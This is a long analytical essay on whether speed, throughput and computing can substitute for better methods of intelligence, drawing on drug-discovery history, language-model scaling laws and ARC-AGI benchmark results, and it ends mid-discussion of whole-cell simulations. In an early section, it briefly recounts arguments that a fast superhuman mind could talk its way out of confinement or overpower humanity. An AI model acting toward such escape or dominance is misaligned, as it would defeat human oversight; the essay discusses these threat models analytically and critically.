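In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but runs faster. Vinge thought that even this would be formidable, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would surely talk their way out. A strongly superhuman mind would need something besides speed. He illustrated this by asking whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

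Vinge's question implies that a dog's mind lacks something human insight requires, and that running it faster wouldn't supply it. A program with ten bits of memory illustrates this limit precisely, because it can be in only 1,024 different states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself forever. Running it on a computer a million times faster only makes it start repeating sooner.

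A dog has far more possible states and constantly receives new input, so it wouldn't go round in a loop. It is probably limited by how much it can hold in mind at once and by its lack of a language in which to record what it learns. Capacity, like speed, is a quantity, and Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory of human evolution suggests that more of it might remove the first limit. The example is good evidence that speed isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether more of something else would be.

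The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, the way people are smarter than chimpanzees. Speed and numbers help with different kinds of work.

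Bostrom argued that any of the three could eventually build the other two. A sped-up researcher, for instance, could quickly do centuries of human scientific work, which might include designing a better kind of mind. This doesn't conflict with Vinge's example, because a sped-up dog can't do everything a human mind can. But Bostrom has to assume that human-level researchers would find such a design given enough time. His argument also doesn't establish how long they would need, or how many slow physical experiments they would have to run.

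### The case that speed and copying are enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book warns of superhuman AI, think a machine might not need better thinking to overpower humanity. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they note that digital minds could think tens of thousands of times faster than people, work without sleep, copy themselves and share experiences. They argue that being far ahead in only one or two of these ways may be decisive, because groups of humans have often dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. Yudkowsky made a related case in a 2008 story about fast thinkers who infer a great deal from little data.

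Their estimate of speed starts from the fact that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest nerve cells fire about a hundred times. At one billion, the ratio is ten million. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, for each firing of a nerve cell:

10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000.

At that rate, a digital mind would get about 27 years of thinking out of every day.

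The figure is a rough estimate of what hardware permits, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't present it as a forecast. They acknowledge in If Anyone Builds It that nobody knows how many operations it takes to simulate a nerve cell's "decision" to fire, and that people must first work out which computations to run. The object-recognition programs of the 1980s show how much depends on finding the right computations, because they performed worse than the brain despite a millionfold advantage in signal speed.

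Their historical example, the Spanish conquistadors, fits the argument poorly. The Spaniards had steel, horses, local allies and the help of smallpox, but they didn't think faster than the Aztecs. The example makes their conclusion more plausible by showing that one society can defeat another without having better brains, but it doesn't support the part about speed. Winning a conflict is also different from understanding a disease. Thinking faster than the opponent may be enough to win a conflict, but a mind studying biology at 10,000 times human speed would soon need the results of its experiments, however well it planned them, and a three-week cell culture would seem to it to take 575 years.

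### When speed can produce quality

There is an argument that, at least for humans, differences in the quality of intelligence are differences in quantity. As the Churchlands explain, mathematicians showed long ago that a simple computer can calculate anything that follows rules, given the right program and enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same. If a superior mind is a program, a person who worked fast enough could therefore produce all of its answers by hand, as Searle produces Chinese answers in his Chinese room thought experiment. A dog couldn't, because it can't follow written instructions, so by this standard the gap between dogs and people differs in kind from any gap between people and machines.

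But the person needs the program, and speed is a poor way to find it. A program of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, is one of 2<sup>1,000</sup> possibilities, or roughly 10<sup>301</sup>, ten times the number of conversations in Block's list. Aaronson mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for human-like conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find.

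Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can’t* that random attempts which succeed only after an immense time are "not intelligence — just Evolution". This understates what evolution does. It keeps what works and builds on it, and it produced human brains without trying most of the possible ones. A search that works this way can eventually turn extra speed into better methods, while the ten-bit program can only turn it into more repetitions.

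## High-throughput biology and the output of new drugs since 1990

Drug companies have spent more than thirty years finding out what extra throughput can do for biology. Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, called the drug's target, and changing what it does. To find such a drug, researchers test many compounds for their effect on the target. In the late 1980s, an industrial laboratory might test several thousand compounds a week. By about 2000, robots in the fastest laboratories could test 100,000 a day. This automated testing is called high-throughput screening.

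Other tools improved quickly too. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s, and that the hours needed to determine a protein's structure with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold in fifty years. The US government's estimate of the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, a factor of about 190,000. If the cost had halved every two years, roughly the pace of progress in computer chips, it would have fallen by a factor of only about 1,400.

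### Eroom's law

New drugs became far more expensive to develop, though they should have become much cheaper if throughput had been the main thing holding medicine back. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues compared the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. They found that the number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, a billion dollars bought about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950. Scannell's team called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell notes that DNA sequencing improved even faster than chips over a period when drug research became much less efficient.

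The decline began about forty years before high-throughput screening, so screening can't have caused most of it. The 2012 paper proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to compete with better existing ones. The paper compared this to a music business in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles, whose records were free and never became boring. Good old drugs stay on the market as cheap generics.
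- Regulators became stricter. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, a 1962 US law required companies to prove that their drugs work. Regulators tend to add safety requirements after a scandal and seldom remove them later.
- Companies hired more people and spent more money in the hope of beating their competitors, without a matching increase in new drugs.
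- Companies put too much faith in basic research and brute force. They moved away from observing a compound's effects in animals or patients and towards testing huge numbers of compounds against single proteins.

The first three causes would have made drugs more expensive even if the new tools worked well, and without those tools the decline might have been steeper. The enormous gains in throughput may therefore have helped, but they weren't enough to make up for everything else. One reason is that most of the cost of a new drug comes from candidates that fail, many of them in trials on patients, and a faster screen saves little of that money unless it also picks better candidates.

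The long decline stopped around 2010. The FDA approved about 23 new drugs a year from 2001 to 2010, and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. Research spending also grew, so drugs per dollar rose much less than approvals did. Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise to better laboratory models of certain cancers and of rare diseases with strong, simple genetic causes. Many of the new drugs therefore help only small groups of patients. The doubling of approvals is also far below the tenfold threshold for transforming biology.

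### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley argue that drug researchers have cared too much about how many candidates they test and too little about predictive validity, which is how well a test predicts a candidate's benefit in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure predictive validity as the correlation, r, between candidates' test scores and that benefit.

A simplified version of their argument uses the average height of the tallest person in a group. The tallest of 100,000 people will usually be taller than the tallest of 1,000, but not by much. Similarly, if test scores follow a bell curve, the best score among 1,000 candidates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best among 100,000 is 4.38 above it. But the best score partly reflects quirks of the test. If benefit in patients also follows a bell curve, the winner's expected benefit is

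r × E(max of N),

where E(max of N) is the average best score among N candidates. The table shows the result in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Correlation r | 1,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates | 10 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.68 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

With a correlation of 0.5, screening 100,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected benefit of the top-scoring candidate from 1.6 to 2.2. Raising the correlation to about 0.68 achieves the same increase with only 1,000 candidates. A laboratory with a poor test (r = 0.2) and 10 million candidates does worse than one with a moderately good test (r = 0.5) and 1,000. Screening more candidates still helps, and it helps more when the test is good.

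Scannell and Bosley's model is more realistic because a company needs a candidate that is good enough for approval, not just the best one available. They calculated what share of the candidates that pass a test would also meet that standard. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved this share more than screening ten times as many candidates. They think most researchers would regard a change of 0.1 as small or wouldn't notice it.

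They also looked at several tests in a row. In one calculation, the top tenth of all candidates passed each test, and the top tenth in patients counted as successes. If four tests had correlations of 0.9 with patient benefit and with one another, a company would screen 22 candidates for each success, and 9% of those that passed every test would fail in patients. With correlations of 0.3, it would screen about 739 for each success, and 52% would fail. An extra test can make the selection worse if it agrees closely with an earlier test but poorly with results in patients. For example, a mouse and a dish of cells might share the same unrealistic feature, so a compound that works because of that feature would look good in both tests.

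Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average validity of the available tests has fallen. Tests that predict well lead to good treatments. Researchers then move on to diseases that still lack good treatments, often because the tests for those diseases are poor. In the middle of the twentieth century, doctors also tried some compounds on patients much earlier than they would now. They tried few compounds, often in badly designed studies, but they could observe the effects in humans.

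This explanation is plausible but hard to check. To measure a test's validity precisely, researchers would have to give people many compounds, including ones that had done badly in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates of validity will be educated guesses at best. Their calculations show that a small, unnoticed fall in validity could have cancelled out a huge gain in throughput, but they don't show that this happened.

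### Using data to improve the test

People who believe in the power of data processing can accept all of this and still argue that processing can raise validity itself. Human genetics is the best example. In the 2000s, researchers found that some people inherit an inactive copy of a gene called PCSK9. These people have low cholesterol and rarely develop heart disease, so the PCSK9 protein, unlike C-reactive protein, looked like a good target. Companies developed drugs that block it, which reached the market in 2015 and reduced heart attacks in a large trial.

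Cheap sequencing and other genetic tests let researchers look for similar clues in hundreds of thousands of people. In 2024 Eric Minikel and others estimated that drug programmes with genetic support for their target were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval as those without it. This is much better evidence for the popular view than the history of screening is, because more data helped researchers choose what to test. However, the comparison wasn't an experiment, and programmes with genetic support may also differ from the others in other ways.

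Genetic evidence can also mislead. People with high levels of lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, have more heart disease, and these levels are mostly inherited. The drug pelacarsen lowers them, but in September 2026 its maker, Novartis, said the drug hadn't reduced the risk of a major heart attack or stroke in a late-stage trial, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. One possible reason is that a lifetime of low levels protects people in a way that a few years of treatment can't.

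Some companies go further and try to predict trial results by simulating patients. The start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials before the results were known. Five of the first six forecasts were right, and the one for pelacarsen was wrong. Publishing forecasts in advance is a fair test, but coin tosses would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time. A specialist who knew the drugs might also do better than a coin, so six trials provide little evidence of what the simulation adds.

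### AI-designed drugs in trials

New drugs go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests whether it does work, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. KSL reports that regulators approve around 12% of drug candidates, a share that has changed little in decades.

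The most widely cited count of AI-discovered drugs in trials, by Jayatunga and others, found 75 that had entered trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, but few had produced results. The ranges in the table below are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true success rate could be from the observed one.

| Phase | Successes | Rate | Range |
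|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |

Historically, 40 to 65% of drugs succeeded in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. AI-discovered drugs seem to do better in phase 1 and about the same in phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests this is because phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates it and how long it stays in the blood, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. AI seems to have improved the design of molecules more than the choice of targets.

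Even the phase 1 advantage is uncertain. Many AI programmes work with familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves. More recently, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* put phase 2 success at 45% for companies built around AI and 29% for the whole industry. If those were the true rates, a study would need about 67 completed phase 2 programmes to have a good chance of detecting the difference statistically, and Jayatunga's team had ten.

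If the phase 1 success rate rose from 65% to 88% and nothing else changed, the share of candidates that reach approval would rise from 12% to about 16%. Even if every candidate were approved, approvals would rise about eightfold. A tenfold increase would therefore require more candidates in trials as well as better ones.

Rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug for which AI both picked the target and designed the molecule. It came from software at the company Insilico Medicine, targets a protein called TNIK, and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported an early phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than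 before, while those who took a placebo could breathe out an average of 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Each of the trial's four groups had about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could have shifted these averages considerably.

The phase 3 trial should give a much better answer, with 320 patients taking the drug or a placebo for a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, notes that the company took 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for preclinical testing, instead of the usual three to four years. That saving of 1.5 to 2.5 years is shorter than the expected wait for approval.

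Other candidates have already failed or been abandoned. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). DSP-1181's developers dropped it despite its good safety record in phase 1, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

As of October 2026, the FDA hadn't approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought for $4 billion. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials, psoriasis improved by at least 90% within 16 weeks in 61% and 52% of patients, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo. In a third trial, more than 35% of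 patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, an existing drug with the same target, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda says the FDA should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The drug's target, TYK2, was already well known, and people who inherit a less active version of that protein are less likely to develop psoriasis. Computing helped produce a better molecule for a target that human genetics already supported, so the trials provide little evidence about whether AI can find new targets that work.

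## What more computing has bought in machine learning since 2012

Faster tools did little to make new drugs cheaper, but more computing has improved results in machine learning for more than a decade. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to recognize objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Researchers had used networks of this general kind since the 1980s, but AlexNet's makers had over a million labelled photographs and two graphics chips fast enough to train a much larger one.

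Sutton's bitter lesson is that computing beats built-in knowledge in the long run. He bases it on cases such as a 1970s speech recognition contest, in which statistical methods that needed far more computation beat methods with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. AlphaZero's success at chess fits this pattern too.

This history is the strongest argument that throughput is what matters, but it also shows that the choice of method matters. Sutton singles out search and learning because they keep improving as computing grows, and many methods don't. Fixed rules about speech sounds would have produced the same mistakes on a faster computer. He also accepts that people must still build in the methods a machine uses to discover things. Modern vision networks, for example, use convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image. Its inventors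 in effect built in the assumption that a cat looks the same anywhere in a photograph.

### What ten times the size and data buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The error, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates error to size and data:

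L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the extra error from limited model size, and the third is the extra error from limited data.

Hoffmann's team got the constants wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the team's results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula with the original constants didn't fit them well. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too much in their paper. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

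The table applies them to a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, then multiplies both numbers by ten at each step. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so each step needs a hundred times as much computing as the one before.

| Parameters | Tokens | Computing | Error from size | Error from data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
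| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |

The first step lowers the error by 0.40, the second by 0.18 and the third by 0.08. Returns diminish because each step cuts the remaining avoidable error by slightly more than half, while E stays constant. The probability the model typically gives the right token rises from 8% to 12%, then 14%, then 15%, and can never exceed about 16%.

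Computing also can't replace data. According to the formula, a model of unlimited size trained on the original 20 billion tokens would still have an error of 2.173, which is higher than the error of the ten-billion-parameter model in the second row.

The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest models in the original experiments had around 16 billion parameters. The constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give B a standard error of more than half its value, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the starting points for the standard fitting procedure are chosen entirely by rule of thumb. The practical advice to increase model size and data together is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against several kinds of disturbance and confirmed it.

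Returns in useful work may not diminish even when returns in predicting text do, because a small fall in error can make a large practical difference. A model that gets each step of a 100-step calculation right 99% of the time will finish correctly 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish correctly 90% of the time.

### How much came from better methods

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computing it takes to reach the same result. By 2020, matching AlexNet took a 44th of the computing its makers had used. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months), roughly a threefold improvement each year.

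From 2014 to 2023 this rate compounds to a factor of about 22,000. The computing that developers used grew about a millionfold in the same years. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues credited 60 to 95% of the gains to larger models and datasets and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. These are the best figures in support of the throughput view, although they cover only text prediction and leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training.

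Later estimates of progress in methods are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To see how much computing adds on its own, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since Meta had used the same methods and data within each generation. They then attributed to better methods whatever progress in leading models computing couldn't explain.

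The central estimate is that methods improved about sixfold a year, but the range runs from one (no improvement) to 50. Most of this uncertainty is about how much computing adds. Two of the LLaMA generations implied an improvement of four or five times a year, and the third implied 20. By the central figures, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through more computing alone would have taken about 500 times as much. Using the least and most favourable LLaMA generations instead gives a range of about 200 to 6,000 times.

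The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of superhuman AI. The paper puts the improvement from 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year, based on the least computing that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability, including levels that other models reached earlier.

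Matching an existing model's performance is easier than reaching that level first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the computing. MIRI's figure also includes improvements made after the initial training, which the 2024 study left out. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the higher one is of little use for estimating how fast anyone can reach a level that no model has reached.

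The importance of algorithms also seems to depend on the performance target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because old methods can reach it with a bit more computing, while a hard target makes them look like nearly the whole explanation. The gains these studies credit to better algorithms may also often come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, though their designs aren't very different. Over that period, developers moved from training on raw web pages to training on text they had carefully filtered or generated. The essay's best guess is still an improvement of about ten times a year, with an 80% chance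 that the rate is between two and 50.

It may not make sense to divide the credit between computing and methods, because some methods help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of recent models gives a factor of over 20,000, but that is mostly guesswork, because the experiments stopped at about a hundred-thousandth of that scale. If the trend is even roughly right, the transformer would have been a modest improvement without the extra computing, which would itself have achieved much less with LSTMs.

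### Prediction or efficient learning

Language models gained their abilities mostly by learning to predict text, and some people conclude that intelligence is prediction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a chief technology officer at Google, argues for this view in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he says that brains are literally computers, that they mostly compute predictions, and that intelligence is the ability to predict and influence the future.

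He bases one argument on an experiment in which random strings of bytes could act on one another as programs in a language with only eight instructions. After a few million interactions, self-copying programs appeared and then grew more complex. He thinks life began in a similar way and became more capable as simple units merged and worked in parallel. He says people also become more capable by working together, since no individual could transplant an organ or fly to the moon without others. His theory therefore emphasises throughput across many cooperating parts more than speed.

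A computed forecast is a real forecast, so Searle's remark in his Chinese room essay that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched is a weak objection to a theory about prediction.

Another problem with the definition is that it ignores how a system came to predict well. A printed tide table forecasts high water years ahead but has no intelligence. Requiring that a system also influence the future would exclude the tide table but still count a thermostat as intelligent.

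In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that avoids this problem. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. A tide table has no intelligence under this definition because it never learns anything. If two people play chess equally well, but one needed 100 games to reach that level and the other needed 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this standard.

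Language models do much worse by Chollet's standard than the quality of their answers suggests. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 95 million by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The model also learned dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. But a gap of this size suggests that people have a better method of learning from what they hear, and that developers have compensated for the model's weaker method with throughput.

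### Puzzles that larger models couldn't solve

Along with his definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has a different rule, remembering old answers doesn't help much.

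For years, larger models hardly helped either. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, solved only about 10%, while people consistently score above 95%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) concluded that large-scale training on text had "plateaued on true generalization".

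The scores improved because developers let the model do more computing on each question, rather than making it larger. The model writes out intermediate steps and, when one idea fails, tries another. Developers train it to do this well by rewarding the attempts that end in a correct answer. It can also make many separate attempts and keep the best.

Suppose a model finds the rule on 10% of its attempts and can check each one against the examples. With 22 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 90%. Another 22 attempts raise it to 99%, so returns diminish here as well. Extra attempts are much less useful if the model can't check its answers, because the most common answer may be wrong, and they don't help at all if it has no chance of finding the rule.

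In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which worked in this way, solved 75.7% of the puzzles. With 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5%, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). The extra computing cut the failures by about half. OpenAI had included the public practice puzzles in o3's training, so part of the jump may reflect preparation for the test.

In 2025 Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, introduced a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. Ordinary people could still solve it without training, since at least two testers had solved each puzzle. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that by November the best entry in a public competition had reached 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was above 90%, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called its cost per puzzle negligible. If brute force alone explained these gains,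 the cost per puzzle should have risen with the scores.

### More effort per move, or a better memory

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and scores more for using fewer actions. People can solve every game. The best model at release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World.

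ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two slightly later models failed. They often noticed what a single action did but didn't work out the general rule. They also mistook the game for another one from their training data, and sometimes completed a level without learning anything that helped with the next. Acting faster wouldn't have fixed these mistakes, because the models misunderstood how the game worked.

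In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor had scored 7.8% on the same version of the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's score and the total cost of the run at six levels of reasoning effort, each with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information carries over between requests. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

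| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to high added 37 points, and raising it from high to maximum added eight. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that reasoning models typically level off like this. The score without any reasoning does not fit this pattern, for no obvious reason.

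With the standard harness, maximum effort gave the best score and, more surprisingly, was also the cheapest setting. Extra thought before each move seems to have reduced the total computing used, probably because a model wastes fewer moves once it has figured out how a game works.

Keeping the model's earlier reasoning made a bigger difference than any amount of reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than it did at maximum effort without them. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was 3.66 times faster with these features and used about half as many tokens. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two changes.

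TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two columns shouldn't be mixed. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Chollet considers the extra features fair if any customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

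People are still much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's standard run at maximum effort would have cost about $190 per game if it had covered all 135 games in the series, and the actual cost per game was higher because the test used only some of them.

### Scale, better training or both

The ARC results are evidence against the idea that larger models alone would be enough. Scores on the first set stayed low for years as models grew, then jumped when developers began training them to reason. The same happened on other tests. In the 2025 study that put 179 models on one scale, every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a forecast from the earlier trend would have been slightly too low.

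But developers needed enormous computing to make the new method work, both to train the models and to run them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research as well as big bets on initial training and on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Companies often don't publish how much computing a model took, so outsiders can't tell how much research and computing each contributed, but both were probably necessary.

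Astra wrote compact notes in its own code-like shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This way of playing is hard to describe as brute force. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but acknowledges that it no longer does.

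Within a game, Astra learned from fewer actions than people did. But Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts earlier experience, and in training Astra needed far more of that than anyone gets in a lifetime. Its score within a game is therefore not enough to show that it is intelligent in Chollet's sense. For someone using the finished model, though, the training is already done, and what matters is how quickly it learns the next task.

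ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they respond immediately to every action.

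## Computer models of proteins and cells since 2012

Living cells are much harder to predict than ARC Prize's games. Researchers have mainly tried to model cells either by having a computer calculate the consequences of known mechanisms or by training a neural network to find patterns in measurements. More computing helps with both, so the results show what computing power can achieve.

### Simulating a whole bacterium

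In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (2012), Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues presented the first model to include every gene of known function in an organism. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They divided the cell's work into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down sugar, and modelled each one with whatever mathematics suited it. The 28 models share a set of variables, such as the number of copies of each protein. The program runs every model for one simulated second, updates the shared variables, and repeats this thousands of times until the cell divides.

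The team searched more than 900 publications for over 1,900 parameters, such as the speeds of enzymes. Some published values contradicted one another. One measurement put the weight of the DNA in a cell at less than a third of what the bacterium's chromosome must weigh. Karr and his colleagues call their parameters experimentally observed, but Georgouli, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, say that less than 30% of them came from measurements. The two groups may differ on whether values borrowed from other species count as measured.

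The model reproduced the bacterium's growth rate and chemical composition, though the team had used those figures to build it. It matched other data less closely. In one collection of measurements from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, every predicted concentration was within a factor of ten of the measured one, but in a newer collection only 70% were. The model also produced a result that nobody had built in, which was that simulated cells that took longer to start copying their DNA then copied it faster, because they had accumulated more of its building blocks. As a result, the length of the whole cycle varied by only 9% between cells, even though the time before copying began varied by 64%.

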